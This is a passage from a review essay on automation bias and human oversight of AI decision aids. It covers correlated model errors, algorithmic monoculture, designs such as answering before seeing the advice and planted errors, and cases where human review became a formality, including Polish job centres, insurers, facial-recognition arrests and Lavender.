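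*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) links this correlation to deference. In the model, each person adopts a shared adviser's answer with probability π and otherwise relies on independent judgment. If the adviser is exactly as accurate as the people, the correlation between any two people's answers is π², so occasional deference has little effect. Ten people who follow the adviser a fifth of the time are still equivalent to about 7.4 independent ones. If they followed it 72% of the time, the share of decisions the agent settled in the Anthropic trial, they would be equivalent to only 1.8.

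*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker adviser can be more useful than a stronger one if its errors are different. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a variance of 1. If she averages her forecasts with those of an equally good colleague whose errors correlate with hers at 0.9, the variance falls to 0.95. If the colleague's errors instead have twice the variance of hers but are uncorrelated with them, it falls to 0.75.

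### Better individuals, worse groups

AI advice can improve each group member's decisions and still make the group's decisions worse. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found that people with AI advice became more accurate but gave more similar answers. They also contributed less "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

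Suppose nine doctors decide yes-or-no cases by simple majority vote. Each doctor is right on 80% of cases, an AI is right on 90%, and all their errors are unrelated.

| How often each doctor follows the AI | One doctor is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 98% |
| A quarter of the time | 83% | 97% |
| Half the time | 85% | 93% |
| Always | 90% | 90% |

Real doctors tend to find the same cases hard, so nine of them wouldn't reach 98%, and the group would lose less accuracy by following the AI. That loss also occurs only if somebody combines the doctors' judgments. A patient who sees one doctor is better off in this example if that doctor always follows the AI.

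In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Park and Tetlock (2024) found that two language models from an earlier generation made more accurate forecasts after seeing the median human forecast. But a simple average of the separate human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

People who judge a case without seeing the AI's answer can still make the same errors as the AI. *Beyond AI advice* examined a setup in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person gave the same wrong answer as the AI more than half the time, without having seen the AI's answer.

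### Asking several AIs

Consulting a second AI may not reveal the first one's mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed, so better models may not solve the problem.

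Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models gains from its size. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

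The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent judges. Models with a correlation of 0.39 couldn't match that however many voted, because their limit is about 2.6. The comparison favours people, though, since Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

Correlated errors also make unanimity less reassuring. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous yes-or-no verdict is right about 98% of the time when they are independent, but only 80% of the time when all three repeat the same source. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user can't tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous panel is entirely right or entirely wrong. They also show that some disagreement is normal in a good panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90%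 of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

It is less clear whether the models' shared errors have spread to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. That figure is partly an artefact, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Spiro then examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study found no significant shift in human forecasts towards the models' predictions after accounting for forecasters' general movement towards the truth.

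This result is only slightly reassuring. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its "after" forecasts began in February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. Metaculus's combined forecasts were also much more accurate than the models' forecasts, so Metaculus users had little reason to copy the models.

Some evidence suggests that AI does not make everyone work alike. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents each analyse the same data on immigration and social policy 20 times, without human help. Codex matched the variety of methods used by human research teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 per human team. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, the agent nearly always chose the same options when nobody had told it which side to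 take. These findings may be compatible, because an agent can try many methods and still recommend the same one each time. The recommendation probably influences a busy analyst more than the range of methods the agent tried.

### When every employer uses the same ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one applicant, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that both firms would rationally choose, even though their hires would be better on average if neither used it.

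Suppose that one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 53%, 28% and 19%. The table shows the chance that she is hired.

| Firms using the algorithm | By a firm using the algorithm | By a firm using its own evaluator | By either firm |
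|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| One | 43.3% | 40.3% | 83.5% |
| Both | 40.5% | – | 81.0% |

Each firm improves its chances of hiring her by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But when both use it, each has a lower chance than if neither did. If the firms rank candidates separately, the one that hires second may catch the first firm's mistake in passing her over, but with a shared ranking it repeats that mistake. The loss is small here, and would disappear if the algorithm put her in the top two more than 82.5% of the time.

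In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that shared algorithms are less of a problem than critics suppose, partly because human evaluators also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with a foreign accent. In their simulations, employers made the best hires by pooling many separate assessments into one shared score. Keeping the assessments separate came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They admit that pooling may not be practical, since someone has to pay for all the separate assessments.

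Another worry is that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly assigned language model, about 20% had none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were unfair.

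*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared how ten language models selected applicants before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants rejected by all the models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the increase in agreement seems to come from better recognition of skills and qualifications. But post-training also made the models less likely to choose older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by all the models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

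Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. That is correct, but the algorithm can still change which people are left without jobs. Bone and colleagues' results suggest that older applicants would do worse if many employers relied on these models.

Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that shared advice can prevent learning. If every employer passes over the same kind of applicant, nobody finds out how well those applicants would have done, so the algorithm's mistake never appears in the data.

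### Records that confirm the advice

Organisations often check an AI system against their staff's decisions, but those decisions are an independent check only if staff made them without the system. For example, the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues went from agreeing with 70% of the AI's flags to agreeing with 88%. A manager who treated their reports as the truth would conclude that the flags had become more accurate, but the reports would look the same if the radiologists had merely become less willing to contradict the AI.

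In child protection, a score can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. The scores in Colorado and Allegheny County predict whether a child will enter foster care, which depends partly on what the agency does. Suppose that a score is worthless, and that an investigator would find grounds to remove a child from 20% of families whatever their score. The loop then works like this:

1. Staff trust the score, so they investigate 60% of high-scoring families and 30% of low-scoring ones.
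2. They remove children from 12% of high-scoring families and 6% of low-scoring ones.
3. The agency's records label these removals as the bad outcome, so a validation study finds that high-scoring families have twice the risk.
4. Developers retrain the model on the same records, and it learns to treat whatever raised those families' scores as a sign of danger.

Staff now have more reason to follow the score because it has been "validated." Real scores aren't worthless, but the same loop can make a mediocre one look good. The Northampton trial supports one link in this loop, because seeing the score led supervisors to place more of the highest-risk children in foster care. Those placements may well have been right, but the number of placements alone couldn't have shown that.

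Deference also hides information that only people have. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when people are reluctant to depart from a recommendation, their decisions reveal less of what they privately know. The judge in the earlier example detained two defendants, although she thought one was twice as risky as the other. Anyone who later trains a model on her decisions will see no difference between the two men, and can't compare how they behaved after release because neither was released.

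An agency can avoid much of this by using an outcome it doesn't decide itself, such as the hospital admissions in the Colorado trial. Cases assigned by chance to staff who aren't given a score, as in Wisconsin, also provide a comparison that the advice hasn't influenced.

### When consistency is worth the lost independence

Independent judges often disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances can get different sentences because they appeared before different judges. Shared advice can reduce this arbitrary variation. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in one algorithm than in the combined choices of many decision-makers.

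Suppose that judges' sentences for a certain crime vary around the appropriate length with a standard deviation of 12 months, while shared advice is always 6 months too harsh. The average squared error is 144 for a single judge and 36 for the advice. By this measure, a judge deciding alone would do better to follow the advice, even though it is biased. Five independent judges who averaged their views would do better than the advice, with an average squared error of about 29. But if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.25 or more, averaging their views would not beat the advice, however many judges there were.

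Most defendants face one judge, so the differences between judges don't cancel out for them. Here, consistency is worth the lost independence if the advice is more accurate than the typical judge and its errors don't keep falling on the same group. Judges also have to follow the advice to a similar extent, because uneven use can widen racial gaps, as happened in Kentucky.

Independence matters more when one person is supposed to catch another's mistake. An appeal judge who sees the same risk score as the trial judge may repeat the error the defendant is appealing against. A court could show the score only to trial judges, but the appeal judge would still read a decision the score had influenced.

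## Which designs keep human judgment independent?

An appeal judge who writes down her view of a case before she sees the risk score has at least one opinion the score didn't shape. Few systems in use work this way. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) point out that public-sector systems usually give their assessment first and leave the official to confirm or change it. Having the person judge first is one of the best-studied ways to protect judgment, and early results with lay people were more encouraging than later ones with professionals.

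### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three cognitive forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table gives the share of correct answers. The first column is roughly calculated from the other two.

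| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to wrong advice. It didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also made less use of good advice. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is very uncertain, but few hospitals would buy a system that erred so often. With a better system, forcing might lower overall accuracy somewhat but help people catch more of the AI's errors.

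Participants also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, although the differences in average ratings were small.

Professionals who answer before seeing an AI's advice may hold on to their first answer too firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs, with 33 possible findings to accept or reject for each. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts immediately, and eight answered first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its verdict immediately agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely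 to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI immediately and 90% for those who answered first. This comparison isn't very informative because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%. The findings on which radiologists normally agree are a better test. On these, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences may be noise. If they are real, answering first lowers average accuracy when the AI is wrong as rarely as this one was (6% of the time).

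Other results are mixed. In two online experiments on judging guilt from witness statements, Agudo and colleagues found that wrong AI assessments did more harm when people saw them before making their own judgment. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs didn't reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing didn't reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

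### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering first helps when a good system breaks down. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. As a further clue that something was wrong, the on-screen picture of each of the last ten sounds came from a different recording.

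Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten, for which the AI's recommendations were all wrong. Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, but this didn't improve their results overall. On the last ten sounds, they accepted 48% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 35% for those who saw the recommendation first.

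The trend across the session differed significantly between the groups, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. Each group had only 24 people, and the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap on the last ten sounds. This evidence is too weak to conclude that answering first does harm.

Participants who gave a first answer were about equally accurate in those answers throughout, so some of them had the right answer and gave it up. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow advice without consulting the evidence against it from people who know that evidence and follow the advice anyway. Making people answer first gets them to look at the evidence, but it can't stop them from deferring afterwards.

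The veterinary radiologists hardly ever gave way to the AI, and these participants may have done so because they were less confident. The radiologists were doing their usual work, but only 17% of the heart-sound participants had experience with this kind of digital recording. On average, the heart-sound group rated their own skill in the middle of the scale. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the session, although their accuracy didn't, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have taken disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. If so, giving a first answer protects people's judgment mainly when they have good reason to believe that answer.

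Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. A single doctor would find a moderate decline hard to spot. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with it on about 26% of cases when it is 90% reliable and on 44% when it is 60% reliable, which is a difference of fewer than two cases in ten. (When it was always wrong, she would disagree on 80%, which ought to be noticeable.)

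A hospital could detect the change much more easily by pooling the first answers of all its doctors. Under the same assumptions, a fall in reliability from 90% to 85% would raise disagreement from 26% to 29%. Detecting that rise would take roughly 3,500 cases before the change and 3,500 after it, which a large department could collect. Answering first could therefore help hospitals monitor the AI even if it doesn't improve the individual doctor's decision. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions.

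### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations made an AI's advice more persuasive without helping people see for themselves when it was wrong, which explanations are supposed to do. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanations highlighted the words or gave the reasons that supported the AI's answer. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

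In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) got a different result with mazes. An AI suggested which exit each maze led to, and was wrong for one maze in five. For some participants it also drew its proposed path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The drawing made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in large ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than the drawing. Over-reliance also fell when participants could earn more for a right answer.

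These results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *L* the effort a person would accept to avoid a mistake. Checking is worth up to *eL* to her. An explanation should then change her behaviour only if

$$v < eL < k$$

where *v* is the effort of checking the advice with the explanation and *k* is the effort of doing the task without it. Suppose *e* is 20% and *L* is 100 seconds of work, so that a check is worth up to 20 seconds. The other times in this example are invented too.

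| Maze | Solving it alone | Checking with the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, path drawn | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | Little: she would solve the maze anyway |
| Large, path drawn | 120 seconds | 15 seconds | She checks instead of accepting |
| Large, written directions | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | None: she accepts the advice either way |

Checking the advice must be easy, and it must also expose errors. A path that goes through a wall is plainly wrong, but a reader can follow an argument for the wrong answer to a law-school question, find it sensible and be misled. The experiments' results are therefore compatible. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task and when a wrong answer produces a visibly faulty explanation. Otherwise, they may only make the advice more convincing.

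A more recent experiment, reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), found both effects. In it, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some were shown which features had contributed to each recommendation. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more such switches. The researchers randomised the explanations but not the trust or the feeling of responsibility, which weakens the evidence for this indirect route.

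The type of explanation may have contributed. If an AI attributes a flat's price to its floor area and neighbourhood, a buyer learns which factors the AI used but still can't check the price. A link to the sale prices of five similar flats nearby would help the buyer check it.

The inequality also suggests that explanations may work less well in practice than in experiments. If the AI were wrong for one maze in a hundred, a check would be worth only one second of the same person's time, and she would accept the advice even with the path drawn. Explanations can't make people check a system that is almost always right unless checking takes almost no effort or they would lose a great deal from a mistake.

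### Showing doubt, withholding advice and arguing both sides

An AI that reports its confidence can help people focus their effort on the cases that need it. In the beer-review experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but they also got feedback after every review and a bonus for high accuracy, which most workplaces don't offer. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference to how well people did.

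The AI could also withhold advice when it is unsure. McLaughlin and Spiess support this with a model rather than a trial, but the beer reviews illustrate the tradeoff. The AI made eight mistakes in 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 on which it was less confident. If it had advised only on the other 25, people would have seen one wrong suggestion instead of eight, but they would also have lost 18 right ones. Whether that would have helped depends on how well they judge the harder reviews alone. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions, so withholding those predictions might have helped them.

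Both approaches need confidence scores that match the AI's real accuracy. The text classifiers in the review experiment were badly miscalibrated until the researchers corrected them, and a system that breaks down may still report high confidence. Withholding a recommendation can also mislead people if the system shows nothing in its place. A radiologist who sees no mark on a scan may assume that the AI found it healthy, so the system should display "no advice" instead.

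Showing people the best case for each side is meant to keep them from relying on a one-sided argument. The review experiment tested this by highlighting evidence for the two most likely answers. People agreed with uncertain advice less often than when they saw evidence only for the AI's answer, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Showing both sides only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either, even when an expert had chosen the explanations.

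Accuracy may be the wrong test for choices with more than one defensible answer. The analysts in the Anthropic trial faced such choices, and the agent seldom explained the case for the option it opposed. Researchers could repeat the trial with an agent that makes the case for both options before stating a preference. If the effect of the coin flips fell well below 72 points, the design would have protected the analysts' judgment. But reading two arguments takes longer than reading one, and an agent can still favour a side by arguing for it more skilfully.

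### The AI as a second reader

An AI can also check a person's work instead of the other way round. An interview study, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, contrasts systems that need clinicians' constant attention with systems that check clinicians' readings in the background. One participant wanted "just a hand to help spot the errors" from AI.

The clinic example from the beginning shows why this could be easier. A doctor who reviews the AI's recommendations has to look for 10 errors among 100 cases. If she decides every case herself and sees the AI's answer only when it differs from hers, she has 22 cases to reconsider, and the AI is right in 16 of them. If she judges all 22 correctly, she could reach the ideal score of 96. The AI won't flag the four cases that both get wrong, and there will be more of these if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.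 *Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore recommends that a health system find out which cases each gets wrong before it relies on one to check the other.

The drawback is that the person still does all the work. A hospital that asked radiologists to read every scan first would lose much of the reading time that AI support saved in the Swedish screening trial.

People may also ignore a second reader that is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) tested five cardiologists on 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability. Without the AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe narrowing 20.6% of the time, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of the errors were in cases where the pressure difference across the valve, one of the usual measurements,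 was low, and the cardiologists apparently trusted this more familiar sign over the AI. With the AI, they did become faster and more consistent, and their referrals for further tests improved.

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a clinic in Nairobi where medical workers used an AI tool to check their notes.

### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then reports whether the screener spotted them. Neely (2026) proposes something similar for people who review AI output in *A human in the loop is not a control*. An organisation would add known errors to the output, measure how many its reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

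This could work because reviewers who check the AI's advice would find errors more often. In the earlier example of an AI that errs once in 500 cases, a reviewer finds an error about every 17 hours. If her employer plants another error in every hundredth case, she finds one about every three hours. But she also needs to hear about the ones she missed. Participants in the heart-sound trial encountered many errors but got no feedback, and most didn't notice that anything had changed.

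The measured catch rate also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught invented numbers far more often than errors that required knowledge of the rules, so a manager who planted only typing mistakes would greatly overestimate the protection that review provides. Small samples also make the measured rate imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%.

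A hospital would also have to make sure no planted error reached a patient. If reviewers come to suspect every recommendation, they may reject more of the good ones. Neely argues for the method but reports no trial of it, so the size of these effects with AI advice is unknown.

### Training, accountability and practice

Courses about AI are probably the easiest remedy to organise. The doctors in Pakistan had taken one and still did worse with flawed recommendations, though the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped a little. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that intervening at the moment of decision works better than teaching people about biases beforehand. Training may be more useful against under-reliance. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, describes a course based on watching others that reduced cognitive biases and made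 people more willing to take advice, though the advice came from humans. Since experts usually resist wrong advice better than novices, teaching the task itself may protect people more than teaching them about AI.

Accountability can encourage people to check AI advice, but it can also encourage them to defer to it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with AI. In the earlier example, this kind of penalty lowered the judge's threshold for release from 25% to 12.5% whenever the algorithm recommended detention. If she instead faced the same penalty for every release that went badly, whatever the algorithm had recommended, her threshold would be 12.5% for all defendants. She would no longer have a personal reason to follow the algorithm, but she would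 detain too many people.

In principle, holding her accountable for her process avoids both problems. The court would check that she had considered the relevant evidence and given her reasons, whether or not she agreed with the algorithm. Her threshold could then return to 25%.

The main difficulty is that people can give good reasons without having thought independently. Most analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated the agent's arguments, and a reviewer who read only their justifications might have approved of them. Recording each person's first view would help, but it takes time and staff may do it mechanically.

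Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill needed to check its advice, but it can harm patients. If AI helps endoscopists find adenomas in an extra 8.1% of patients, then doing one procedure in ten without it means finding them in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids this harm and provides feedback. The Polish endoscopists' results also suggest that days without AI don't guarantee careful work. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing advice may also preserve skills, though their trial didn't test this. If it does, that would be a reason to use it even if it doesn't improve the immediate decision.

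### The remedies compared

In the table, "laboratory only" covers online experiments and professionals working on past or simulated cases. It describes the evidence discussed here.

| Remedy | Where tested | Evidence | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Laboratory only | Mixed: helped lay people resist wrong advice, but not physicians | Less use of good advice | People keep a wrong answer or give up a right one |
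| Explanations | Laboratory only | Help when they make checking easy and expose errors | Time to read them | They make wrong advice more convincing |
| Showing confidence | Laboratory only | Mixed: good results with reviews, no clear gain with meals | Little | The AI is confident and wrong |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Not tested | Supported by theory | Loss of some good advice | People read silence as "all clear" |
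| AI as second reader | Laboratory; also in clinical use | Depends on different errors; cardiologists' accuracy barely improved | The person does all the work | People ignore it, or share its errors |
| Best case for each side | Laboratory only | Less agreement with uncertain advice, no clear gain in accuracy | More reading | One side gets the better argument |
| Planted errors | Airport screening; not tested with AI advice | Plausible | Removing the errors safely | Planted errors are easier than real ones |
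| Training about AI | Laboratory only | Trained doctors still did worse with flawed advice | Staff time | People know the risk but defer anyway |
| Accountability for process | Not tested | Supported by theory | Record-keeping | People borrow the AI's reasons |
| Regular work without AI | Not tested as a remedy | Indirect and conflicting, from colonoscopy | Some patients lose the AI's help | People work less carefully on those days |

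## When does human review become a formality, and can the law prevent it?

A reviewer can have training, a well-designed screen and the right to reject advice, and still approve nearly everything because her employer gives her no time to do otherwise. This is usually hard to establish from outside. In several of the best-known cases, the evidence is a plaintiff's complaint or interviews with anonymous staff, and the organisation denies the claim. More is known about Poland's system for sorting unemployed people, because auditors, campaigners and courts all examined it.

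### One override in a hundred

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that put each unemployed person into one of three groups. The group determined what help the person could apply for. The third group, around 30% of the unemployed, got very little. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the score came from 24 pieces of information, some of which clerks collected in an interview. The clerk could then accept or change the result.

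Early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 of the system's results, and later figures stayed below 4%. Agreement is usually weak evidence of deference, but this rate of changes is too low to dismiss. If a clerk and the system made independent mistakes and each was right about 99.5% of the time, they would disagree on only 1% of cases, and the staff didn't think the system was that good. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should be changed.

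AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time. Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, and they had to justify changing the system's result but not accepting it.

The override rate probably makes the clerks look more passive than they were. They entered the interview answers themselves, and some chose answers that would produce the group they wanted, which the system recorded as agreement. Some offices also treated the score as only one part of a broader assessment.

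Even a careful clerk couldn't have found or corrected one of the system's main faults by reviewing one person's file. The ministry had tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, partly for financial reasons. Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. A digital rights foundation obtained the scoring rules after a court case, state auditors found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the system used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

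### Insurers, police and an army

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company stopped paying for care once the predicted period ended, and disciplined staff who deviated from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to make coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the government's Medicare criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract proceed and dismissed several others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

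The complaint alleges an error rate of 90%, on the grounds that patients win about nine in ten appeals. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would check the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals could be almost anything. Appeals would still be a very poor safeguard, because they would correct at most 18 mistakes in 10,000 refusals.

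ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to a former company doctor, reviewers signed off on rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account. It said its software was a simple tool that matched treatments with diagnoses to speed up payment for routine procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

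Robert Williams's case is better established. Facial-recognition software matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to his old driving-licence photo, and a security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft then picked him out of six photos. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches, but he was innocent. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people on facial-recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

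A photo line-up that follows a facial recognition match adds very little evidence, although it looks like independent confirmation. Suppose police search 10 million photos, and the software wrongly matches the image to one face in a million. The search will return about ten innocent people, all of whom resemble the thief. If a witness then picks out one of them, this mostly confirms a resemblance the software had already found. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams therefore bars arrests based only on a match, or on a match plus a line-up that follows directly from it.

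The reports with the highest stakes concern Israel's bombing of Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, this check would have caught an error only when the system had marked a woman.

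The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. This account differs from the published interviews on both what the software did and how carefully people checked its output, and outsiders can't resolve the dispute from the interviews.

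### What makes a review nominal

The table shows which conditions appeared in each case. A dash means that the evidence described above doesn't address the point.

| Case | Time | Pressure to follow the output | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Too little to consider decisions in detail | Changes needed a justification | The interview, coded into set answers |
| UnitedHealth (alleged, denied) | – | Discipline for departing from the prediction | – |
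| Cigna (reported, disputed) | 1.2 seconds on average | – | Patient files, reportedly unopened |
| Facial-recognition arrests | – | – | Little or none |
| Lavender (reported, denied) | About 20 seconds | – | Little, according to the officers |

An output target can limit overrides even if the employer encourages them. In a hypothetical example, a clerk has to finish 60 files in a seven-hour day. Each file takes her 5 minutes if she accepts the advice and 20 if she rejects it and has to write a justification. Accepting everything takes 300 minutes, which leaves 120. Each override takes an extra 15 minutes, so she has time for at most eight, or 13% of her files. If she thinks the system is wrong in a quarter of them, or 15, she will have to approve seven decisions she disagrees with or miss her target.

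Having to justify an override doesn't by itself make a review a formality. Allegheny County's hotline staff faced a similar requirement and still often overrode their tool, as judges do. But both groups had other evidence to weigh against the score. A reviewer who has only the AI's output can do little more than approve it.

### Blame without control

If one of these decisions goes badly, the record contains the name of the person who approved it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

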